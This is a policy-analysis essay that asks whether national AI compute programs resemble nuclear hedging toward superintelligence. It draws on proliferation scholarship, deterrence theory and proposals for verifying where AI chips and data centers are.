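# Are national compute programs a form of hedging toward superintelligence?

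## Nuclear hedging, and why the idea is applied to computing power

Nuclear hedging is a strategy in which a state acquires most of what it would need to build nuclear weapons but deliberately stops short of building them. This keeps the option open without the full risks of owning a bomb. The idea goes back at least to the 1970s, though the first comprehensive study appeared only in 2002. Scholars of nuclear proliferation have since applied it to countries as different as Japan, Sweden and Iran.

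Governments are now giving money and political support to another technology that has many ordinary uses and, some strategists believe, a decisive military one. They build or sponsor large data centers, which house the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). A data center can serve banks, hospitals and tax offices, but it might also help one day to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in all strategically relevant activities. Whether building this capacity counts as hedging in the nuclear sense depends first on what "nuclear hedging" means, and scholars have not always used the term in the same way.

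### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Levite and Dalton (2026), who work on nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, separate three terms in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that other writers often use interchangeably. They define nuclear latency as advanced nuclear capability that builds up as a by-product of peaceful or other military programs, with no plan to create a weapons option. In nuclear hedging, a state deliberately develops the capabilities it would need for weapons but chooses, for now, to go no further. The nuclear threshold is the most advanced form of hedging. A state at the threshold could acquire at least one explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to, and they expect it to have an intention, a program, a plan for conversion and some idea of how to profit from its position.

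They compare such a state to a mountaineer. Latency is the lower slopes, where people out for an afternoon's walk share the path with people bound for the summit, and nobody watching can tell which is which. Hedging is the stage higher up, where the climber has brought equipment, learned to use it and crossed cliffs and glaciers, but can still wait or go home without losing much. The threshold is a base camp just below the peak, where going on and turning back are both risky and other people may try to force the climber up or down.

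Levite and Dalton regard a state as past the threshold once it has produced the nuclear cores and other weapon components, even if it keeps them in separate buildings. India and Pakistan were in this position in the 1990s, hours or days from an assembled bomb.

Scholars still most often quote the definition of nuclear hedging that Levite gave in *Never Say Never Again*, a 2002 article in *International Security*. It describes hedging as "a national strategy of maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain ..." for acquiring nuclear weapons relatively fast (as quoted in Bowen and Moran, *Living with nuclear hedging*, 2015). The option must rest on the state's own technical capacity, and the state must be able to produce the weapons within several weeks to a few years.

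This definition is looser than the 2026 one in one respect, because a state that only appears to have the option also qualifies, even if it is bluffing. The two can be reconciled on timing, since the limit of three to six months applies only to the threshold. A state two years away from a bomb can be a hedger under either definition.

Bowen and Moran summarise this as "nuclear latency with intent". They also point out that Levite's first study left open how an outsider could recognise a hedge. A country may build a complete nuclear fuel industry for entirely benign reasons, so having one does not prove that the country is hedging.

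Bowen and Moran's formula uses "latency" more broadly than Levite and Dalton do. For Bowen and Moran, the term describes a state's capability regardless of its intent, so a hedger is a latent state with a purpose. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), an article on Iran's program, uses the term the same way. Levite and Dalton don't count a state with that purpose as latent. Their narrower usage has a practical advantage, because "latency" and "hedging" then indicate different things about what a government wants.

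Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, argued in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024) that almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build nuclear weapons if it really wanted to. He called latency, in this wide sense, a continuum and the default condition of the nuclear age. The label "latent" therefore conveys rather little about a country, while calling it a hedger is an accusation.

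*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* lists what states hope to gain by developing the ability to build a nuclear weapon but stopping short of building one: prestige, bargaining power, and some deterrence, since an attack might provoke them to finish the weapon. Often, states also stop because their elites cannot agree to go further. The same closeness to a weapon that offers these gains also creates danger, because other states may fear that the last step is near and respond with sanctions or bombs.

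Iran experienced both. It halted a covert weapons program in 2003 and then concentrated on enriching uranium. By October 2023, it could have produced enough weapons-grade material for a first bomb within weeks. During the regional war that followed, its officials threatened for the first time to build weapons if an enemy crossed certain lines. The threats may have restrained the United States early on. But Israel and the United States struck Iran in June 2025, and the article concludes that the program had invited attack. Scholars remain divided on whether nuclear latency generally deters or invites attack. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, for instance, found evidence that latent states are less likely to become targets in a dispute.

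### Why the treaty leaves room

Nuclear hedging is possible because the same enrichment plants can produce uranium for reactors and for bombs. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90 percent.

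A plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the sorting needed to make weapons-grade uranium. Suppose it starts with a thousand atoms of natural uranium and keeps all seven useful ones. It must remove some 825 of the others to reach 4 percent, 140 more to reach 20 percent, and about 27 more to reach weapons grade. Levite and Dalton note that uranium above 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful uses, which is why Iran's stock at 60 percent caused such alarm. Reactors also provide a second route to a bomb, because their spent fuel contains plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can extract for new fuel or for a weapon.

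Officials understood the difficulty from the start. The American Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, which Ford quotes, acknowledged that no international guard could stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants in its own territory. It proposed giving other countries similar plants, so that a seizure would bring no lasting advantage.

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" them. They also accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency. But the treaty does not define "manufacture". The agency's inspectors verify that a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete, but they have no comparable mandate over warhead design or missiles. Levite and Dalton conclude that a state could reach the threshold while complying with its obligations.

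This was deliberate. According to Levite and Dalton, the negotiators knew that many governments would renounce the bomb only if they could return to it in an extreme emergency. A member may withdraw on national security grounds with ninety days' notice, and nothing in the treaty prohibits it from making or stockpiling weapons-usable material under safeguards while it remains a member. The bargain assumed that weapons-grade material would be hard to make and hide, and that states without weapons would mostly refrain from amassing it on a pretext.

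Lawyers and diplomats still dispute how much the NPT permits. Bowen and Moran describe how Iran presented every objection to its centrifuges as a denial of its rights under the treaty, an argument that won sympathy among non-aligned countries and support at home. Ford rejects the claim that Article IV, which concerns peaceful nuclear energy, gives every country a right to enrich. Even if he is correct, a grey area remains, because the lack of a right to enrich does not amount to a ban on enrichment.

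### Four ways to pursue a bomb, and three ways to hedge

Vipin Narang, a political scientist at MIT, studied how states pursue nuclear weapons, whereas most earlier research on proliferation was about why they want them. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguished four strategies: hedging, sprinting, sheltered pursuit and hiding. His later book, *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), divides hedging into technical, insurance and hard hedging, and derives a state's strategy from a short sequence of questions. Shaw (2022) sets out the questions in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of the book.

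The sequence begins with whether a state faces an acute threat to its security. If it doesn't, Narang expects technical hedging, in which the state develops relevant technology but goes no further. Its position on the bomb is "explicitly not now, but implicitly not never". The government openly declares that it is not building a weapon, but its investments leave one possible and it takes care not to rule one out. Argentina and Brazil are the examples in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, a January 2022 account of the book. Levite and Dalton report that Brazil even prepared two shafts for test explosions, but never used them and sealed them in 1990.

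A state that faces an acute threat but has a great power's formal promise of protection becomes an insurance hedger. It forgoes nuclear weapons for now and relies on its ally, but it states what would make it change course and shortens the time it would need to build a weapon if the ally let it down. Japan is Narang's main case. It has a large civilian nuclear industry, which defense minister Satoshi Morimoto called a "latent deterrent", and has long been able to separate plutonium. Narang observes that whenever the region grows more dangerous, Japanese leaders of all parties hint in public at going nuclear and the United States responds by reaffirming its protection, so the hedge influences the ally as much as the enemy.

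Levite and Dalton are more cautious than Narang about Japan. They write that it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but that there is little public evidence of active plans for a weapons option. They and Narang agree about the plutonium but disagree about how much weight to give politicians' hints. A similar disagreement is likely wherever the hardware has a legitimate civilian use.

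Narang uses the term "hard hedger" for a state that faces an acute threat without a protector but lacks agreement at home on building a bomb. Such a state's position is "explicitly not now, but explicitly not never". It debates the possibility of a bomb openly, but there is no political majority for building one. The standard examples are Sweden and Switzerland after the Second World War, whose history Switzer (2024) summarises in *Seeking The Bomb*, a review for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*. Both countries stood outside NATO and confronted the Soviet Union alone, and both worked toward nuclear weapons until the late 1960s. In Narang's account, they stopped because they doubted whether a bomb would make them safer, not because of technical trouble or foreign pressure. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* also classes Iran between 2023 and 2025 as a hard hedger.

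Where the domestic agreement exists, the state stops hedging and pursues the weapon. A country too strong for others to stop can sprint, which means building the bomb as fast as possible. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all sprinted. A weaker country may find shelter with a great power that needs it for some other purpose, as Pakistan did with the United States after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Every other country has to hide its program. Switzer reports that of the ten states that tried to build a bomb in secret, only South Africa succeeded.

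Narang's scheme covers at least 29 countries that made some effort toward nuclear weapons, and according to MIT it correctly predicts over 85 percent of the historical cases. The reviewers give reasons for some caution about that figure. Switzer finds the reasoning partly circular, because a state usually considers a bomb only when it already feels threatened, and the theory's first test is whether there is a threat. He adds that a signed treaty matters less than a government's belief that its protector will honour it, and he regards the result as a rule of thumb. Shaw objects that Narang studied only countries that had explored the nuclear option, so the theory cannot explain why others invested heavily in nuclear technology without ever considering a weapon.

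Shaw's point matters if the scheme is applied to AI, because a large computing program may belong to the group that Narang left out. In Narang's history, the United States and China, now the two strongest AI powers, also both sprinted to the bomb. A theory built on that history would suggest that they will race outright rather than hedge.

### From uranium to chips

Compute means the specialised chips that train and run AI models, and also the amount of calculation they perform. Training creates or improves a model by processing huge quantities of text, images or practice problems and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output gets better. Inference means running a finished model for its users, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Many chips can do either job, so a data center's owner can shift capacity between training and inference. Superintelligence,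 which does not exist yet, would be a product of training. AI systems might do much of the research themselves, which would also require a lot of inference.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, urges governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. It argues that chips, like uranium, are hard to produce, and few producers can master the manufacturing. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count and customs officers can stop, whereas ideas and data cross borders easily. The paper further argues that compute largely determines what a model can do, citing a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its scores on standard tests.

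That evidence supports treating compute as a bottleneck, but it does not show how much compute would be enough. Nuclear inspectors work with definite quantities for a first simple weapon: 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Nobody has a comparable number for superintelligence.

The same paper proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that seeks sole control of superintelligence must expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival has grounds to act before the project is complete, because its survival is threatened whether the leading state loses control of its AI and endangers everyone, or keeps control and may be able to dictate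 terms to everyone else. The rival might start by spying, then covertly interfere with training runs, then launch cyberattacks on power and cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb the data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues contend that the AI superpowers are already in this situation, whether or not they have acknowledged it.

On this logic, a rival's data center is suspect even if nothing unusual happens there. Satellites can find the building but can't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a model meant to secure dominance, and the work could change from one month to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use inspections and other forms of transparency to distinguish destabilizing projects from acceptable uses, so that nobody sabotages a facility that merely runs consumer services. Until such arrangements exist, foreign intelligence services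 have to infer a government's purpose from its chips, electricity contracts, budgets and public statements. Nuclear analysts have made similar inferences for decades and have often been wrong, as Levite (2019) found in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* when he reviewed estimates that ascribed weapons intent to states with little or none.

MAIM would also give a government a motive to hedge. If openly racing for superintelligence invites sabotage, a cautious government might prefer to build general-purpose computing capacity, use it for ordinary work and wait. To other countries, this would look the same as building computing power only for the economy. Judging by what happened to Iran, holding back would not guarantee safety either.

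### Two meanings of hedging

Scholars of international relations also use "hedging" in another sense, to describe a state that avoids committing itself to either of two great powers. The state may trade mainly with one and buy its weapons from the other, while joining no alliance that would force it to choose. It hedges because it does not know which power will prevail, or which will prove the more dangerous partner.

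Nuclear hedging concerns a capability that a state might one day complete, while hedging between great powers concerns its alignment. A country can do one without the other. Japan, an insurance hedger in Narang's terms, is firmly committed to the United States but prepares for the alliance to fail. A government that buys AI chips from American companies and telephone networks from Chinese ones is hedging between great powers, but its purchases need not have anything to do with superintelligence. The two kinds of hedging are easily confused in discussions of national AI policy because computing power involves both technological ambition and dependence on foreign suppliers.

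"Hedging" here has its nuclear sense. A national compute program is a plan that a government runs, funds or sponsors to expand AI computing capacity on its territory. Some of these programs aim at sovereign compute, which is capacity the government can use or direct without another country's permission. The question is whether governments are deliberately using national compute programs to acquire most of what superintelligence would require, while holding back from the final pursuit of it. The question applies to three groups of programs: Stargate and the federal programs in the United States; East Data West Computing and the national computing network in China; and the sovereign compute funds of Europe, Canada and other parts of Asia.

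## What would have to be true for a compute program to count as hedging

A test for compute programs can start from the four features that Levite and Dalton expect of a nuclear threshold state: an intention to get that far and, for now, no further; a program to acquire the means; a plan to turn them quickly into weapons; and some idea of how to profit from the position. These describe the most advanced hedgers, and other hedgers need not have all four. A less advanced hedger must have acquired some of the means on purpose, since otherwise it would only be latent, but its ideas about converting them or profiting from them may be vague. For a compute program to count as hedging, then, the state needs at least an intention and a program to acquire the means. A conversion plan and an idea of how to use the position would suggest that the state is at or near the threshold.

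A fifth condition, which separates hedgers from sprinters, is that the government says it is not pursuing the weapon, or at least not yet. Levite and Dalton don't list this disclaimer separately, but they observe that a threshold state has to make its sensitive work look peaceful while drawing political benefit from it.

| Condition | Nuclear program | Compute program |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Leaders want to be able to build a bomb but choose not to build one yet | Leaders want to be able to pursue superintelligence but choose not to pursue it yet |
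| Means | Fissile material, warhead expertise, delivery vehicles and forces that can handle the weapons | Chips and electricity that the government can direct, and the people, software and data to train leading models |
| Conversion plan | A prepared route from stored material to a working device | Legal powers, engineering work and a team ready to move chips from ordinary work to one large project |
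| Use | Threats or bargains that rest on the bomb the state could build | Threats or bargains that rest on the AI the state could build |
| Disclaimer | A public assurance that the program is peaceful | A public assurance that the government is not seeking superintelligence, without a permanent renunciation |

### What would meet the conditions

A government would show its intention most clearly by formally stating that the country may one day need superintelligence and sizing its compute program accordingly. Some nuclear hedgers were nearly that frank. In the 1970s and 1980s, Taiwanese officials described the threshold itself as their goal. Levite and Dalton don't require such frankness, because a government can reach the threshold through informal or implicit choices, and may decide only partway through to stop there.

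A stated wish for AI leadership or digital sovereignty would not be enough, because a government that only wanted cheaper cloud services or foreign investment might use the same words. A promise to build superintelligence as soon as possible would not count either, because it leaves out stopping short of building it.

The goal also has to be superintelligence, not merely very good AI. The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as humans at the vast majority of intellectual tasks. An AGI could do any remote worker's job, and a finance ministry might well want that option without wanting anything more powerful.

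In February 2024, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared the means of building a nuclear weapon to the parts of a car, such as the engine and gearbox, and suggested that Iran had made the parts. Nuclear analysts mostly watch one part, the fissile material, because it is easier to measure than a warhead design or a military doctrine. In AI, the part that is easier to measure is chips. But a country with many chips and nobody who has trained a large model is like a country with enriched uranium and no idea how to build a warhead. Buying chips therefore only partly meets the condition of having the means.

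The means also have to last. Levite and Dalton point out that fissile material keeps well, whereas facilities, knowledge and staff deteriorate. Chips lose their value much faster than uranium because everyone else keeps buying more of them, so a government has to keep buying too if it wants to preserve the option. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a possible pause in AI development, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a country that bought one large cluster and then stopped would after two years have a sixteenth of the capacity of a rival that started with the same amount and kept growing.

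Chips should be easier to convert than uranium, since the same chips can serve customers and researchers. Much of the plan would concern people and law: who may interrupt customers' work, which team takes over, and where that team gets a strong model to start from. Some of it would concern engineering, because chips spread across many sites may need better network links to train one model together.

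Gan assumes that a leading developer at full speed spends half its compute on making models more capable, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on customers, and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. Under these assumptions, moving every chip that serves customers to capability research would speed up progress by about 38 percent. The inputs are illustrative, but they suggest that a developer already at the frontier would gain rather little from a conversion plan, whereas a country whose chips do no research would depend on one entirely.

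Because data centers are easy to convert, a plan to convert them is harder to prove. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast nuclear technology, whose infrastructure is visible and occupies a narrow niche, with AI, whose civilian and military applications often work identically. The ability to change a data center's work is therefore not evidence that its owner plans to do so. Better evidence would be a contract that lets a ministry requisition the machines, or a rehearsal in which it took them over.

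A government would meet the disclaimer condition if it said that its data centers were for business and science and denied that it was seeking superintelligence, without ruling it out forever. This is close to the "not now, but not never" of Narang's hedgers. Silence is harder to interpret, because a government that has never thought about superintelligence is silent too. A government with no interest in superintelligence would also sincerely deny seeking it, so the disclaimer can't confirm that a state is hedging. The condition is useful mainly for ruling out governments that have announced a dash for superintelligence.

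### How a state can use a weapon it has not built

The remaining condition is an idea of how to use the position. It is not obvious how a country can deter anyone with a bomb it hasn't built. According to Fuhrmann's *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, any deterrent requires that the defender be able to hurt or thwart an attacker, that there be some chance it will, and that the attacker believe it will be spared if it holds off. Fuhrmann describes three ways a country without nuclear weapons might meet these requirements: deterrence by proliferation, by delayed attack and by doubt.

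In deterrence by proliferation, a country threatens to build nuclear weapons if another state does something it has warned against. The other state's punishment is having to live with a new nuclear power. Fuhrmann opens with Yugoslavia, which by 1966 had reactors and a small plutonium reprocessing plant near Belgrade. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč warned that the country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that the choice lay "least of all" with Yugoslavia. Kukoč also predicted a third world war, so his threat went beyond acquiring the weapons. A purer case came in 1961, when Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser declared that Egypt would obtain atomic weapons at any cost if Israel built them.

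A government might announce that it will start its own superintelligence project if a rival starts one, or if an ally cuts off its access to advanced models. Other states might take this threat seriously even if the country was far behind, since a hurried project could lose control of its AI. But the threat works only if other states believe the government is content to hold off otherwise, so a government that is already building as fast as it can cannot use it.

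Fuhrmann adds that such threats may fail when the target is more worried about something else. North Korea probably expected its first nuclear test, in 2006, to make South Korea more interested in getting a bomb, but tested anyway because it feared the United States more. Two leading AI powers focused on racing each other would likewise have little reason to care that a third country might join in.

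Deterrence by delayed attack relies on a further threat, that the country would build a bomb after a war had begun and then use it. Fuhrmann's example is Japan, which has no nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections. In 1999, the US Defense Intelligence Agency thought Japan could make a crude device within a year. Fuhrmann thinks China and North Korea might be wise to treat Japan as if it already had nuclear weapons. This illustrates the reasoning, but it is not evidence that either country has ever held back because of Japan's ability to build a bomb.

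The AI version would be a country that came under attack, turned its data centers over to a crash project and used the resulting system to strike back, for example with cyberattacks. This looks like the least promising of the three mechanisms. A quick conquest or a well-aimed strike can end the effort before the defender is ready, which is why nuclear programs scatter, bury and move their equipment. On the eve of the Gulf War, an Iraqi scientist hid centrifuge parts under a rose bush in his garden. A working data center can't be hidden that way because it needs a large supply of electricity and cooling, and Hendrycks and colleagues name both as targets for sabotage. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* adds that even a very powerful AI might take years to change much, whereas the effect of the bomb was immediate.

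In deterrence by doubt, rivals don't know whether the country already has a bomb. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash program to make a nuclear device by the following April. Iraq never got one, but General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition forces, feared that it might have one and use it on his troops as they crossed the desert. The coalition attacked anyway and freed Kuwait in February 1991.

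Doubt about a state's AI capabilities would be easy to create. American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles in paper filters, and even then some officials in Washington refused to believe it. The Modern War Institute expects no comparable way to detect the first superintelligence. Sarah Kreps, in her collection with colleagues, argues that the long approach to AGI may leave states deeply unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. If states would be unsure anyway, their doubt would be evidence of a strategy only if a government worked to deepen it, for instance by hinting at a secret model.

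Hinting would also be dangerous. Fuhrmann considers doubt to be the mechanism most likely to provoke an attack. Fuhrmann and Kreps counted eighteen cases between 1942 and 2000 in which governments seriously considered striking a rival's nuclear plants to stop it from building a bomb.

Fuhrmann concludes that this works only when the stakes are high enough for the threat to be believable and rivals know that the country has an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Belgium and Argentina could have built a bomb about equally fast in the early 1980s, but only Argentina was actively working on fissile material, and only Argentina worried other governments. Most national data centers are more like Belgium's industry than Argentina's enrichment plant. They give a country some of what it would need, but they aren't evidence that it is thinking about superintelligence. A government-run project to train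 frontier models would be a much clearer signal.

A state can also use its program to bargain. According to Levite and Dalton, Sweden's exploration of nuclear weapons in the 1950s brought it American help with civilian nuclear energy and a tacit promise of protection. Italy planned to develop a weapon with France and Germany and ended up with a place in NATO's nuclear sharing arrangements. A government with a respectable compute program might similarly agree not to build its own frontier model in return for guaranteed access to an ally's. This use is the easiest to imagine, and it requires no threat of war.

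### Earlier uses of the nuclear comparison

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. Researchers have also borrowed some nuclear terms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for example, uses "breakout time" for how long a country would need to develop dangerous AI capabilities, probably in breach of an agreement or while being monitored.

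*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) seems to come closest to applying nuclear hedging to computing power. It recommends that European countries follow the example of Japan's nuclear industry and pursue "AI latency", the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly if they suddenly lost access to the leading ones. Ward-Jackson and McBride argue that Europe can't afford to compete with the best American and Chinese models, and that a fully independent European technology industry would cost an estimated $300 billion and take a decade.

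The proposal is surprisingly complete. It calls for shared computing capacity and datasets, a permanent laboratory that adapts openly available models, and enough skilled people to do the work. Governments would practise switching from one supplier to another. They would also agree in advance which events, such as sudden export restrictions, count as a crisis and what would trigger building a full-scale model, much as NATO members have agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

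In Levite and Dalton's terms, this is hedging rather than latency, because the participating countries would create the option deliberately and prepare to use it. It has an intention, a program and a conversion plan, and Ward-Jackson and McBride expect it to deter as well. But it has the wrong goal, because a country that can build a good enough substitute for a foreign model is protecting itself against a cutoff and may have no interest in superintelligence. A program could fail the test for this reason alone, even if it met every other condition.

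A post by Tom Reed on the Effective Altruism Forum also uses "hedge" in its everyday sense, describing an allied project to build a frontier model for about $500 billion as the only true hedge for middle powers if the United States restricts access. This too is insurance against dependence, but it differs from nuclear hedging, in which a state holds back from building the bomb, because the allies would build the model.

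Nobody appears to have argued in print that national compute programs are a form of nuclear-style hedging toward superintelligence. The idea is an inference from research on nuclear proliferation and on AI governance. Hatz argues that an analogy between two technologies can supply useful concepts and warnings even when they differ a good deal, and that finding where it fails is also instructive. These are reasonable grounds for asking whether governments are hedging, but the analogy alone can't show that they are, because the differences between uranium and chips could change the answer.

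### Where uranium and computing power differ

No treaty obliges governments to forgo superintelligence. A nuclear hedger in the NPT has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and it hedges by staying close to having them. Without such a promise, a government has little to disclaim and, strictly speaking, no commitment to break out of.

But nuclear hedging is older than the NPT, which was concluded in 1968 and took effect in 1970. About thirty states explored nuclear weapons or a threshold capability between the 1950s and the 1980s, and Sweden was working on its option well before the treaty existed. These states were hedgers because they chose to wait. Without a treaty, governments have one less reason to wait, so anyone who calls a compute program a hedge has to give another, such as fear of sabotage, doubts about whether superintelligence would stay under control, or cost. An agreement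 might change this. Gan discusses a proposal called Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Compute that either country kept during such a pause would resemble a nuclear threshold capability far more closely than anything a government can hold without an agreement.

A more serious difference is in the last step, because even if someone found an equivalent in chips for the inspectors' 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, it would soon change. As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains, better algorithms and hardware gradually reduce the compute needed for a given AI capability. A country could move closer to superintelligence just by keeping the chips it has while methods improve elsewhere. It is also possible that no amount of compute would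 be enough without some further discovery.

Levite and Dalton warn, however, that an estimate based only on fissile material can be very misleading, because other parts of a weapons program may be far ahead or far behind. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site, although it had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. India set off a nuclear device in 1974 but probably didn't start making weapons until the 1980s or early 1990s. Analysts had to weigh several signs together in those cases, and they could do the same with AI to estimate how long a country would need to catch up with the leading developer. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how far a country is from a weapon, but this AI estimate could only show whether a program is getting closer to the leader, not how far the leader is from superintelligence.

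Another difficulty is that a government using its compute every day may be moving toward superintelligence even if it says it is waiting. A country can leave enriched uranium in storage for years, but chips that run AI models bring in money for more chips, and the models help researchers develop better models.

In Gan's model, the problem would persist even if everyone stopped making AI models more capable. A country six months behind a halted leader, in his example, would need twelve months to catch up at the start of a pause. Because compute keeps growing during the pause, after two years the same country could secretly close the same gap in less than six months.

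Nuclear analysts face a similar problem, because countries enrich uranium for power stations as well as for bombs. To tell whether a country is working toward a bomb, they look for steps that peaceful use doesn't need. The best answer for AI is to draw a similar line between work that serves customers and research that makes the most advanced models stronger. Gan describes a pause with such a line, in which each side declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and training takes place only in data centers open to audit. On this view, a government can add any number of chips and still be holding back, as long as they aren't used for frontier research. But if a country's developers are already training the strongest models they can, the country isn't holding back in any useful sense, and its government can hardly be hedging with those same machines.

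Finally, the option may not belong to the state. Levite defined hedging as a national strategy, and the Manhattan Project's scientists worked for the government in isolation. Private companies now lead AI development. If a company owns the chips, employs the researchers and decides what to train, the government may have no say in whether anyone holds back.

One reply is that governments will take charge when it matters. The 2024 essay *IV. The Project*, from Situational Awareness, forecast that the American government would end up running the effort and that the leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily. But this was an outsider's forecast, not a government plan. A better reply is that ownership matters less than authority. Ward-Jackson and McBride would let France count the private company Mistral as its national AI capability. A state could reasonably count a private company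 this way if a law, shareholding or contract let it direct the company's machines in a crisis.

If the government has no such right, the program may still be good industrial policy, but it gives the state no option of its own. This matters most when the owner is foreign, because the data center can then be part of another country's option. The owner's home government might order the owner to cut off the host country just when the host most needs access.

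## Evidence that separates hedging from its rival explanations

A government that is hedging will probably sponsor a large data center, but so will many governments that aren't. An observation favors hedging over another explanation only to the extent that it would be less likely under that explanation. National compute programs have at least five other explanations: commerce, industrial policy, insurance against losing foreign supply, open pursuit of superintelligence, and hidden pursuit of it. A program may combine several of these, since the ministries that pay for it may want different things.

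### Five rival explanations

The commercial explanation is that companies build data centers to make money, and the state gains a latent capability as a by-product. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts spending on computing clusters by the largest American technology companies at about $670 billion this year. If commerce is the reason, chips should go wherever electricity arrives soonest, paying customers should keep them busy, and projects should change hands when business plans change. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, OpenAI dropped a plan to expand its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft took up the adjacent 900-megawatt site. A government counting on one very large cluster for an emergency would have had reason to object.

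Commercial motives can coexist with an interest in superintelligence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe "transformative AI" as the single goal of the worldwide building boom. But a company's pursuit of that goal does not show that its government shares it.

If national compute programs are industrial policy, governments subsidise computing much as they might subsidise steel or railways, to create jobs, gain prestige and give domestic firms cheaper inputs. We would then expect officials to choose sites with regional development in mind, share the capacity among many users and measure success in investment and growth. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, places China's East Data West Computing in a series of national projects that previously moved water, electricity and gas across the country. At a 2014 workshop summarised by Pilat in *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, one participant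 explained Japan's nuclear program in a similar way, arguing that Japan had never decided to build nuclear weapons and had pursued nuclear technology for industrial and prestige reasons.

A government that insures itself against losing foreign supply wants its hospitals, banks and ministries to keep working if another country cuts off chips, cloud services or models. It may pay extra for domestic ownership, hold some capacity in reserve and prepare to train a substitute model, as Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend for Europe. Narang's insurance hedging has a similar name, but its fallback is the weapon itself. Supply insurance is easy to mistake for hedging because both involve preparing for an emergency. The main difference is the scale of the fallback, since a good enough model for a tax office should need far less compute than an attempt at superintelligence.

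If a government were openly pursuing superintelligence, it would announce the goal and use its best chips for the largest training runs it could manage. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel chartered by Congress, had recommended a Manhattan Project-like program to achieve AGI. This was only a recommendation, and its goal was AGI rather than superintelligence, but it illustrates what open pursuit might look like. Such a program would need almost the same equipment as a hedge, so an outsider would have to know how the government is using its chips now to tell the two apart.

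Hidden pursuit is hard to test because a government that hides its project well leaves the same public record as one that has no project. In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of the same commission, said of China's AI developers: "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." He advised Americans to always assume this. That may be prudent for a defense planner, but it doesn't help anyone judge a particular program, because the assumption stays the same whatever the evidence shows.

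A secret project would still need chips, though, and outsiders can look for chips that are unaccounted for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners, which leaves room for a hidden cluster.

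Electricity use could also reveal a hidden data center. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for finding data centers above about 10 megawatts, but a government could disguise the building. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) judges that a data center would be easier to hide in an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the sea floor or in a mine, because deliveries and staff would attract little attention there. Missing chips or unexplained power use would support hidden pursuit, but a publicly announced data center would not.

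### Signs that worked in nuclear cases

Nuclear analysts also struggle to distinguish hedging from its rival explanations. Levite (2014) observed that many of the activities a weapons program needs can be explained in many other ways. *Toward a Nuclear Firewall* (Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) therefore sorts nuclear activities by how well they fit a peaceful purpose, and tests the method on historical cases. It marks peaceful activities green, dual-use activities yellow, and activities with only weapons applications red. Enrichment is yellow, so whether it suggests a weapons purpose depends on the quantity, the timing and the rest of the country's program.

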